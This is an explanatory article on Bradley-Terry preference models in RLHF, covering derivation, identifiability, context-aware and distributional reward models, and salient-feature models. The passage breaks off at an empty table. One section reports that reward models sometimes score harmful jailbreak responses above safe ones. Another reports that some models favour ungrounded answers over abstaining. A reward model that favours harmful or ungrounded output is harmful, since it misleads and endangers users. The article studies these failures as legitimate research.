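# Bradley-Terry preference models with context and annotator skill, and what edits add to binary comparisons

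## The Bradley-Terry model and its use in RLHF

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two options. It assigns a number to each option and makes the probability of picking one over the other depend on the difference between the two numbers. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking items that judges had compared two at a time. AI researchers now use it to convert human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" into a numerical reward, and then train a language model to produce answers with a high reward. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The plain model has no term for the circumstances of a judgement or for the ability of the person making it, and the only input it accepts is a choice between two options. Researchers have proposed changes on all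 of these points, mostly by altering one part of the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of option A, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. Bradley and Terry's original version gave each item a positive "strength" p and set the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so an item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times out of three. The two versions are the same model, with p = e^r.

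### Origin and derivation

The 1952 paper appeared in *Biometrika*. *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley's later review of the field, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the areas where such methods were used most. In these applications, items from a fixed list, such as recipes or teams, are compared repeatedly, and the statistician wants one score for each. An extension by A. Springall, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley–Terry model*, matters more for AI. It makes the logarithm of an item's strength a linear function of the item's measured properties, so the model can score an item that nobody has compared with anything.

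*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind one derivation of the formula. Each response has a true reward. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, perceives each response's reward plus an error and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

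The calculation is short. Suppose the annotator perceives A's value as u. The probability density of that event is e^(r(A)−u) · exp(−e^(r(A)−u)), and the probability that B's perceived value lies below u is exp(−e^(r(B)−u)). Multiplying the two gives the density of "A comes out at u and wins". Adding this up over every possible u, with the substitution v = e^(−u), leaves

∫ e^(r(A)) · exp(−(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) · v) dv = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

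with v running from 0 to infinity. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) turns the right-hand side into σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the same argument gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, with the normal cumulative curve in place of σ. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, so the Gumbel assumption is a practical choice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several other derivations and adds a formal measure of simplicity, which the Bradley-Terry model maximises among models that meet certain plausible constraints.

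The derivation leaves open where the errors come from. In the version of Sun and colleagues, each annotator has fixed biases, and the randomness comes from drawing the annotator at random from a population. The errors could equally come from a single person whose judgement varies from one occasion to the next. Both explanations give the same probability for a single comparison, so they cannot be distinguished using a dataset with one judgement per pair and no record of who made it. If the spread of the errors is s instead of 1, the probability becomes σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s), and the plain model absorbs s into the rewards. Models with a skill parameter let s differ between annotators.

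### From comparisons to a trained language model

In RLHF the options are two responses to the same prompt, so the reward r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers start with a language model already trained to imitate good answers and have it write two or more responses to each of many prompts. Annotators say which response is better. The developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

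The reward model is normally a copy of a language model in which a small new layer, with a single number as its output, replaces the layer that predicts the next word. Fitting it means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which is the statistical method of maximum likelihood. In practice one minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

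where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one that lost. A pair to which the model already gives a gap of 1 in the right direction adds 0.31 to the loss. A pair with a gap of 1 in the wrong direction adds 1.31, and it also pulls on the parameters harder, since the slope of the loss is the probability that the model gives to the choice that did not happen (0.73 against 0.27). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Liu and colleagues point out, the whole exercise is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

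Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per response than a sports league has per team. Sun and colleagues contrast them with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a reward-modelling dataset, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses provide N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores requires on the order of N log N. When the method works, it does so because the network predicts scores from the text, as Springall's version predicted them from measured properties. The network therefore learns about one response mostly from judgements of other responses that it represents similarly.

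For the last step, training the language model, the objective is

maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The weight τ sets how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Many papers call this weight β, but others use β for an annotator's skill. Without the penalty, the language model would drift towards odd texts that the reward model overrates. The optimisation is usually a form of reinforcement learning, and early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

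Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It uses the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best model gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, so one can put the log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the rewards and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, again by maximum likelihood. DPO is simpler to run, but it keeps every assumption of the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning.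 He also describes a side effect in which training lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, but lowers that of the chosen one by less.

### The early systems and current practice

The pipeline was developed between 2017 and 2022. Lambert treats the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as the main reference. In that work, people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games. Work on language models followed from 2019, with summarisation as an important early application. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became standard. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Its annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, so OpenAI averaged the loss within each prompt to stop the reward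 model from overfitting.

No leading developer would now stop at that recipe. Training after the initial phase now relies much more on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a passing software test. DeepSeek R1 is the best documented example, though its final stage mixed checkable rewards with reward models of general preference. Several 2026 systems, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train about ten or more specialist models and then combine their skills by having a single student model learn from all of them. Language models also do much of the judging now, either by labelling pairs for training or by acting as the reward model, although Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than conventional reward models on tests built for the purpose.

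Comparisons remain the usual format where no program can check the answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert states that almost everyone who collects preferences trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" with the Bradley-Terry loss. The formula is the same whether a person or a machine made the choice, but the meaning of the resulting reward differs. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 built pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected response from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

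### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change any choice probability or the likelihood of any dataset, because c cancels in the reward gap (r(x, y_w) + c) − (r(x, y_l) + c). In statistical terms, comparisons identify reward gaps but not rewards, so even unlimited data could not determine whether a response has a reward of 2 or 200.

When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the rewards are even less determined, because the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt. We can't tell whether an answer to a cooking question with a reward of 5 is better than an answer to a legal question with a reward of 3, unless the network happens to generalise in a way that puts both rewards on a common scale. Sun and colleagues propose that annotators also compare responses to different prompts, which would link the scales. The constants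 are harmless when training the language model, because they shift the average reward of every possible model by the same amount and leave the optimum unchanged.

Multiplying all rewards by 2 doubles the gaps between them, so a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88 and the fit to the data changes. Comparisons therefore determine the scale of the reward, but only relative to the spread of the errors, which the plain model sets to 1 for everyone. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same winner. This is true for a system that generates several answers and keeps the best, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the solution depends on r/τ and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the KL weight τ.

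### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Real judgements need not follow the formula. It implies, for instance, that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C, and by a definite margin. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the standard procedure returns in such cases. They start from the observed preference probability ω, the share of comparisons between two given responses to a prompt that the first one wins. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average, over the compared pairs, of

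ω log(ω / q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω) / (1 − q)),

where q is the probability that the fitted model gives to the same choice. This is the KL divergence between the observed and the fitted probabilities. Fitting thus finds the nearest set of probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model can express, which mathematicians call a KL projection. If the observed probabilities already have Bradley-Terry form, the nearest set is the true one and the fit recovers it.

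The average in this result weights each pair by its frequency in the data, so the fit depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, even though annotators have a clear preference in each. If the data contains no comparisons between A and C, the fit reproduces the other two pairs exactly, with reward gaps of 0.85 each, but predicts that 84% will prefer A to C when only 30% do. Both are the best Bradley-Terry fits to their data, so more data of the same kind would not change them.

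Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on a toy problem with 16 items, known true probabilities and a small neural network. They distorted the probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, without changing the projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the network learned nearly the same reward in both cases, but its average error in predicted probabilities was 0.066 with the distorted data and 0.028 with the undistorted data.

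They also show that the formula holds whenever the winning and losing responses come from two separate sources, independently of each other given the prompt. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the "good" source is than the "bad" one to produce the text. Pairs from a large and a small model, like those behind Olmo 3, would meet this condition if no later filtering linked the two responses. The formula would then fit perfectly, but the reward would measure how much a text resembles the large model's output rather than the small one's. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks what people want. Pairs in which someone produced the winner by editing the loser break the condition, and Pukdee and colleagues single them out as a warning sign.

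With limited data, accuracy in their analysis also depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true reward gap between two responses. The model ranks a pair correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so estimates can be rougher when the margin is wide. Connectivity describes how well the compared pairs cover the responses the reward model will be used on. It is the lowest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of how much the two functions disagree about gaps in the compared pairs to how much they disagree on the test responses. A value near zero means that two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree on the test responses. In the simplest case, where each item in a fixed list has its own score, connectivity is zero when the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

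Pukdee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and evaluating them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

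SHP has the smallest margins and still beats the two safety-oriented datasets, which is consistent with the idea that coverage matters. But the evidence is weak. There are only four datasets, UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on data like its own, and the correct answers in the test came from another reward model rather than from people. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also rank in the opposite order from what the theory predicts, although the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

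### How much one comparison tells

Comparisons cost money, so it helps to know how much each one contributes. The usual measure is information gain, which is how much one response from a person is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Liu and colleagues list expected information gain among the criteria a system can use to choose its next question.

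Suppose that one of two responses is better by a known gap g, and that either is equally likely to be the better one. The uncertainty at the start is exactly 1 bit. An annotator picks A. If A is the better response, this had probability σ(g), and if B is, it had probability 1 − σ(g). Since the two cases began equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of σ(g) that A is better. The uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy

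h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), at p = σ(g).

The same uncertainty would remain if the annotator had picked B, so the information gain is 1 − h(σ(g)). For a gap of 1, p = 0.731 and h = 0.731 × 0.452 + 0.269 × 1.895 = 0.84, so the gain is 0.16 bits.

| Gap g | σ(g) | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
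| 3 | 0.953 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

When the gap g is small, the gain is roughly 0.18 g² bits, so halving the gap cuts the information to a quarter. At a gap of 0.3, it would take more than sixty independent judgements of the same pair to become nearly certain which response is better. The gain here stays below 1 bit however large the gap, and no comparison can exceed 1 bit because its answer has only two possible values.

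Large gaps are the informative ones in the example because the size of the gap is given and only its direction is in doubt. When the direction is clear and the size is in question, small gaps are more informative. Liu and colleagues show that a comparison's contribution to estimating the reward's parameters is then proportional to σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), where g is the gap. This is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so comparing a bad answer with an excellent one gives little information about how bad it is.

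### What the formula leaves out

The reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response. A request for a summary may come from someone deciding whether to read a document or from someone who will never open it, and the better summary may differ between the two. Annotators must settle on a purpose and a standard before they can choose, and the dataset seldom records either. Lambert lists the framing of the comparison and the interface among the influences that a reward model combines into a single number.

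The formula also has no index for the annotator. Liu and colleagues state the assumption that all annotators share one reward and one error distribution, which gives a careful expert's choices the same weight as a hurried guesser's. If annotators differ in values as well as in care, the fitted reward is an average that may describe none of them.

Finally, an annotator can only choose between two responses. Lambert mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, marks on individual words and written critiques as alternatives, and adds that developers do not often use the richer kinds extensively because they are harder to collect. An annotator who sees a wrong date in the second line of the better response can only report that the response is better. Correcting the date would pick out one text from a very large number of possible texts, so the feedback would no longer be limited to one bit.

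## Adding the context of the judgement

Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses can agree as little as 65% of the time, according to research cited in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., NeurIPS 2024). Some of this disagreement comes from context, which is whatever a judgement depends on besides the two responses, such as the reader's knowledge of the subject or the criterion the annotator applies. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats all of the disagreement as random error.

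### Context as an input to the reward

Pitis and colleagues split the judgement into two steps. The first selects a context z, and the second compares the responses within that context:

P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B))

Within any one context this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the order of the responses can reverse from one context to another. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the better answer under the context "be scientific" may be the worse one under "explain like I'm five". In practice z is text added to the prompt, so the reward model needs no new components.

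*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) gives a more statistical version, with reward uᵀΘφ(x, y), where u lists features of the person, φ lists features of the prompt and response, and Θ is a matrix estimated from the data. A difference in skill is a special case that multiplies every reward gap by the same factor, whereas a difference in criterion can change which response has the higher reward.

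Often the context is uncertain. Pitis and colleagues then define the reward as an average over the possible contexts, r(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) · r(x, z, y), where p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the prompt. Write Δ_z for the true reward gap in context z, and put a hat on the model's estimates. The error in the overall gap is then at most

Σ p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

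The first sum is the error in judging within a context, and the second is the error in guessing the context. Suppose response A is better than B by 2 for beginners and worse by 2 for experts, and 70% of the people who send this prompt are beginners. The true gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 in favour of A. A model that estimates both gaps correctly but puts the share of beginners at 40% gets −0.4 and picks B, and all of its error comes from the second sum.

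A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is preferred, but the context is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context "the preferred response is A" leaves nothing to judge but is as hard to guess as the answer. Pitis and colleagues expect an intermediate level of detail to be useful, because there should be fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses. If so, annotators might be more useful describing contexts than ranking more pairs. The averaging also assumes that a gap of 2 means the same amount in every context. Comparisons cannot confirm this, because they only measure gaps relative to the spread of errors.

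### Datasets in which the context decides

The approach only works if reward models use the context, and most existing data could not test this. Preference Bench, an earlier dataset, attaches a criterion to each pair, but an ordinary reward model chose correctly 89.4% of the time without the criterion and 91.5% with it. Pitis and colleagues therefore built the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) datasets, in which every pair of responses has two contexts that favour opposite responses, so a model that ignores the context is right about 50% of the time.

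They started with 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback that had no explicitly correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria for each prompt and a response to suit each one. It then checked its own proposals and rejected, for example, those with a criterion that reasonable people would not adopt. Next it wrote a scenario for each criterion, which had to imply the criterion without stating it, and filtered the results again. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one scenario the student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the other for a business competition.

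Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on about 34,000 samples. About 20,000 came from RPR and the rest from UltraFeedback, with generic contexts such as "overall quality". The table gives the share of pairs on which each model chose the right response.

| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
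| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The RPR columns favor the fine-tuned model because it was trained on data from the same process. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test because another group made it, and fine-tuning still raised the score by about 11 points. The other models scored 11 to 15 points lower when given a scenario instead of a criterion, which matters because a deployed system is more likely to have information about a user's situation than about the exact standard they apply. The labels are also synthetic. Pitis and colleagues checked 100 samples of each version themselves, without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

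### Pooling judgements from different contexts

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that when context is hidden, the standard fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives.

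The reason lies in how maximum likelihood works. Let p(A, C) be the share of annotators who prefer A to C, and suppose that all pairs are equally common. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, so for every response A

Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ p(A, C),

where both sums run over all the other responses C. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number it actually has. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, because σ is an increasing function. Predicted and actual wins are equal, so the order of the rewards must be the order of the actual wins.

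For example, suppose 60% of annotators are experienced programmers who judge an answer to a coding question by how quickly they can use it. The other 40% are beginners who judge it by whether they can follow it. Each annotator always picks the answer with the higher utility, meaning its value to them.

| Answer | Utility to experts | Utility to beginners | Average utility | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
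|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: code only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| B: code, short explanation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.31 |
| C: code, long explanation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% | −1.24 |

Answer A has twice the average utility of B, and a majority prefers A to both B and C. The pooled reward still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C while the beginners rank A last. The fitted model also predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar three-option example to prove that the pooled reward can contradict average utility even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair.

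Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A Borda count gives little extra weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on these users' choices teaches the chatbot to omit information that matters a great deal to a minority. But a small group with extreme preferences could dominate a system that followed average utility.

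Comparisons alone can't determine which answer has the highest average utility. If A were worth 4 to the experts instead of 10, everyone would still make the same choices, but the averages would be 2.4, 3 and 2, and B would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. The standard fit does recover it in one case, where context adds an independent random amount to each response's utility, drawn from the same distribution for every response. The example doesn't meet this condition, because context moves A by 10 points and B not at all.

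A Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the experts falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would drop from 70% to 40% and A would come first.

The result holds only loosely in real datasets. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, points out that it requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. The mix of pairs also affects the fit. If nobody had compared B with C, the fit would have placed A 0.41 above both. Since most responses in reward-modelling data appear in a single comparison, the Borda count describes the method's tendency better than it describes any particular model's output.

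Asking the same person repeatedly can recover some of the lost information if individual choices are noisy. Suppose half of all users favour A over B by a reward gap of 3 and the other half favour B by 1. A then wins 61% of single comparisons, the same as if everyone favoured it by 0.45, even though the average gap is 1. Repeating the question would distinguish the two cases, because in the first, half the users would choose A 95% of the time and the other half 27%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions this takes, building on a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues that one comparison per user is not enough to recover average utility.

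### Predicting a spread of rewards

If the context is missing, a reward model can at least indicate where it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the model predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

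where Φ is the normal cumulative curve. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward values. The spread represents disagreement between contexts and does not shrink to zero as the data grows. The formula treats the two rewards as independent draws, although in reality one person with one criterion judged both responses, so the spread is a rough guide to disagreement.

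Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

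They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in several ways and tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with annotators on ordinary prompts. "Low end" means ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted rewards.

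| Reward model | Training criterion | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

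A harmful but useful answer scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its scores are widely spread and the lowest are poor. DPL without this cautious ranking did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. The method also detected that the data mixed two criteria. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

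Caution is a drawback when the disagreement is harmless. In the coding example, ranking by the low end would put B above A for everyone, including the experts who want A. DPL can show that opinions of A differ, but without the context it cannot determine who should get A. *MiCRo* (2025) models the data as a mixture of several preferences and uses the context to choose among them.

### Context created by the pair

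The contexts so far apply equally to both responses. A comparison can also create its own context, because people notice the features on which the two responses differ most and may ignore the rest. The standard a person applies to response A then depends on whether it is compared with B or C, so no single reward for A explains all its comparisons.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, begin with an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues in which people judged which of two US legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should do at least as well against C as against B. Bower and Balzano's explanation is that A differs from the other two in one obvious respect, while B and C are similar and force people to weigh everything.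 Their model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ w_k · (A_k − B_k)), summed only over the salient features k.

A_k and B_k are the two options' values on feature k, and w_k is the weight people give to that feature. The salient features are the t features on which the options differ most. If t equals the number of features, this is the plain model with a reward based on features.

With t = 1, three features of equal weight are enough to produce a cycle. Let A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2). Each option's values add to 3, so someone who used every feature would be indifferent. But A and B differ most on the first feature, where A leads by 2, so A wins with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.88. A person with stable weights can therefore produce a cycle, which the plain model cannot represent.

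The weights are identifiable only if the differences in salient features, taken over all pairs, span the feature space. If a feature is never salient, its weight cannot be estimated from the data. The method also requires specifying the features and the salience rule in advance, but t can be tuned on held-out data.

On the district data, Bower and Balzano trained on 5,150 comparisons and tested the estimated ranking against seven sets of people's full rankings. The salient-features model beat the plain version on six of the seven. Its average rank correlation with people's rankings was 0.48 on one set, against 0.20 for the plain version, and 0.42 against 0.06 on another. On a second dataset, where people compared shoes for qualities such as comfort, the two models performed about equally well. The benefit seems to depend on whether people's choices show the inconsistencies that the model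 explains.

### Inferring a new person's reward from a few comparisons

When the context is a profile of the person judging, a system can try to infer that profile from the person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set according to five invented user profiles. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo some of each user's choices, asked it to write a profile, and gave that profile to their fine-tuned reward model as context. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile.

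Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give their model a person's earlier comparisons instead of a written profile, and it predicts the next choice without retraining. Person i's reward is φ(x, y)ᵀθ_i, where φ contains known features and θ_i is that person's weights. Their mathematical analysis uses a one-layer transformer. It summarises the person by averaging the feature differences between the options, each with a positive or negative sign according to the choice, and then applies a fixed linear map learned from other people.

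They prove that this model can remain wrong about a new person even with unlimited examples. For example, if there is only one feature, with weight θ, and the options always differ by 1 on it, the average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.91 into 1.96 instead of 3. With several features, such distortions can change which option the model favours.

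The paper's proof does not support its conclusion that adapting to unseen people from comparisons alone is impossible, even for expressive transformers. Tanh has an inverse, and ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's comparisons would recover the weights. The obstacle is the fixed linear map, which a larger network need not have. In a simulation, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5% on familiar kinds of people to 69.4% on a new kind, but this could also reflect the narrow range of people in its training data.

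The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap g, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. Clear choices are therefore faster. If choices count as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals 2g, which a linear map can use. The averages require several people with the same reward to judge each pair, which is a demanding assumption for a method meant to deal with diversity.

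Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the new kind of person in the simulation to 87.5%, while its accuracy on familiar kinds dropped slightly to 90.5%. Sun, Xu and Wei also used records of 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. In that test, response times raised accuracy on people outside the training group from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with 4. Neither test involved comparing texts, where reading time would probably make up much of the response time.

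Giving a model someone's past choices does not guarantee that it learns from them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the example comparisons and left the text unchanged. The swap rarely changed predictions that had been correct. The models may have relied on other cues, such as the topics a person had asked about.

### Who supplies the context, and what happens when it is wrong

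Pitis and colleagues tried several sources of context on data from real users and annotators. For HHH, a set of human judgements about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, they wrote one criterion for each category themselves, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. For comparisons from Chatbot Arena, they had GPT-4 guess the criterion from the prompt and the two responses, which raised accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%. That last figure is not achievable in use, since a criterion written to fit a known choice may reveal the choice, but the contrast suggests that guessing the context is the harder of the two steps.

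To test whether models follow a context that conflicts with their usual standards, the researchers added an instruction to reward bad responses. A model that followed the instruction would agree with users' choices on Chatbot Arena much less than half the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3% of those choices, the fine-tuned model with 51.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 69.8%. A model that falls back on general quality is partly protected against a mistaken context, but it will also ignore a correct one.

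Tests published after these 2024 systems found similar weaknesses. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. Supplying either one improved accuracy by 12.11% overall, but no model exceeded 75% with the full description, on pairs selected so that the right context would allow 100%. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the context is a source text that the response must stick to. Most of the reward models and open-weight language models scored only slightly above chance. Many favoured short responses, and they often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the source text did not contain the answer. Fine-tuning on suitable pairs helped in most categories, as it had with RPR.

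A context can also be accurate but not apply. Someone who usually enjoys jokes may not want one in a letter of condolence. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this by pairing a situation where a known preference applies with one where it should be set aside. A model that always uses the preference scores zero, as does a model that never uses it.

Training data can also attach the wrong context to a judgement. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of responses from written criteria and scores each response twice, using one judge that is given the criterion and one that is not. The method discards prompts for which the criterion makes no difference. It then ranks the remaining pairs by how well the criterion explains why one response won, because even when the criterion matters for a prompt, the winner may be better for an unrelated reason.

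## Adding the annotator's view of the state and of the AI's abilities

Annotators sometimes compare unfinished behaviour. In the 2017 work with Atari games, they watched short clips of an AI in the middle of play. They could judge a clip by what happened in it or by what was likely to follow from its final position. An annotator who looks ahead also has to guess how well the AI will act from there, and the plain Bradley-Terry model has no term for that guess.

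### Three ways to score an unfinished clip

The models in this section use terms from reinforcement learning. A state s is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V_π(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards if the AI follows π. The advantage Adv_π(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is than what π would do on average, calculated as the expected total reward after taking a and then following π, minus V_π(s). An asterisk means that the policy is the optimal one, which has the highest value in every state, so Adv*(s, a) is never above zero.

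All three models keep the formula P(A preferred to B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)), with a skill parameter of 1, and differ only in how they score a clip.

| Model | Score of a clip | What the annotator judges |
|---|---|---|
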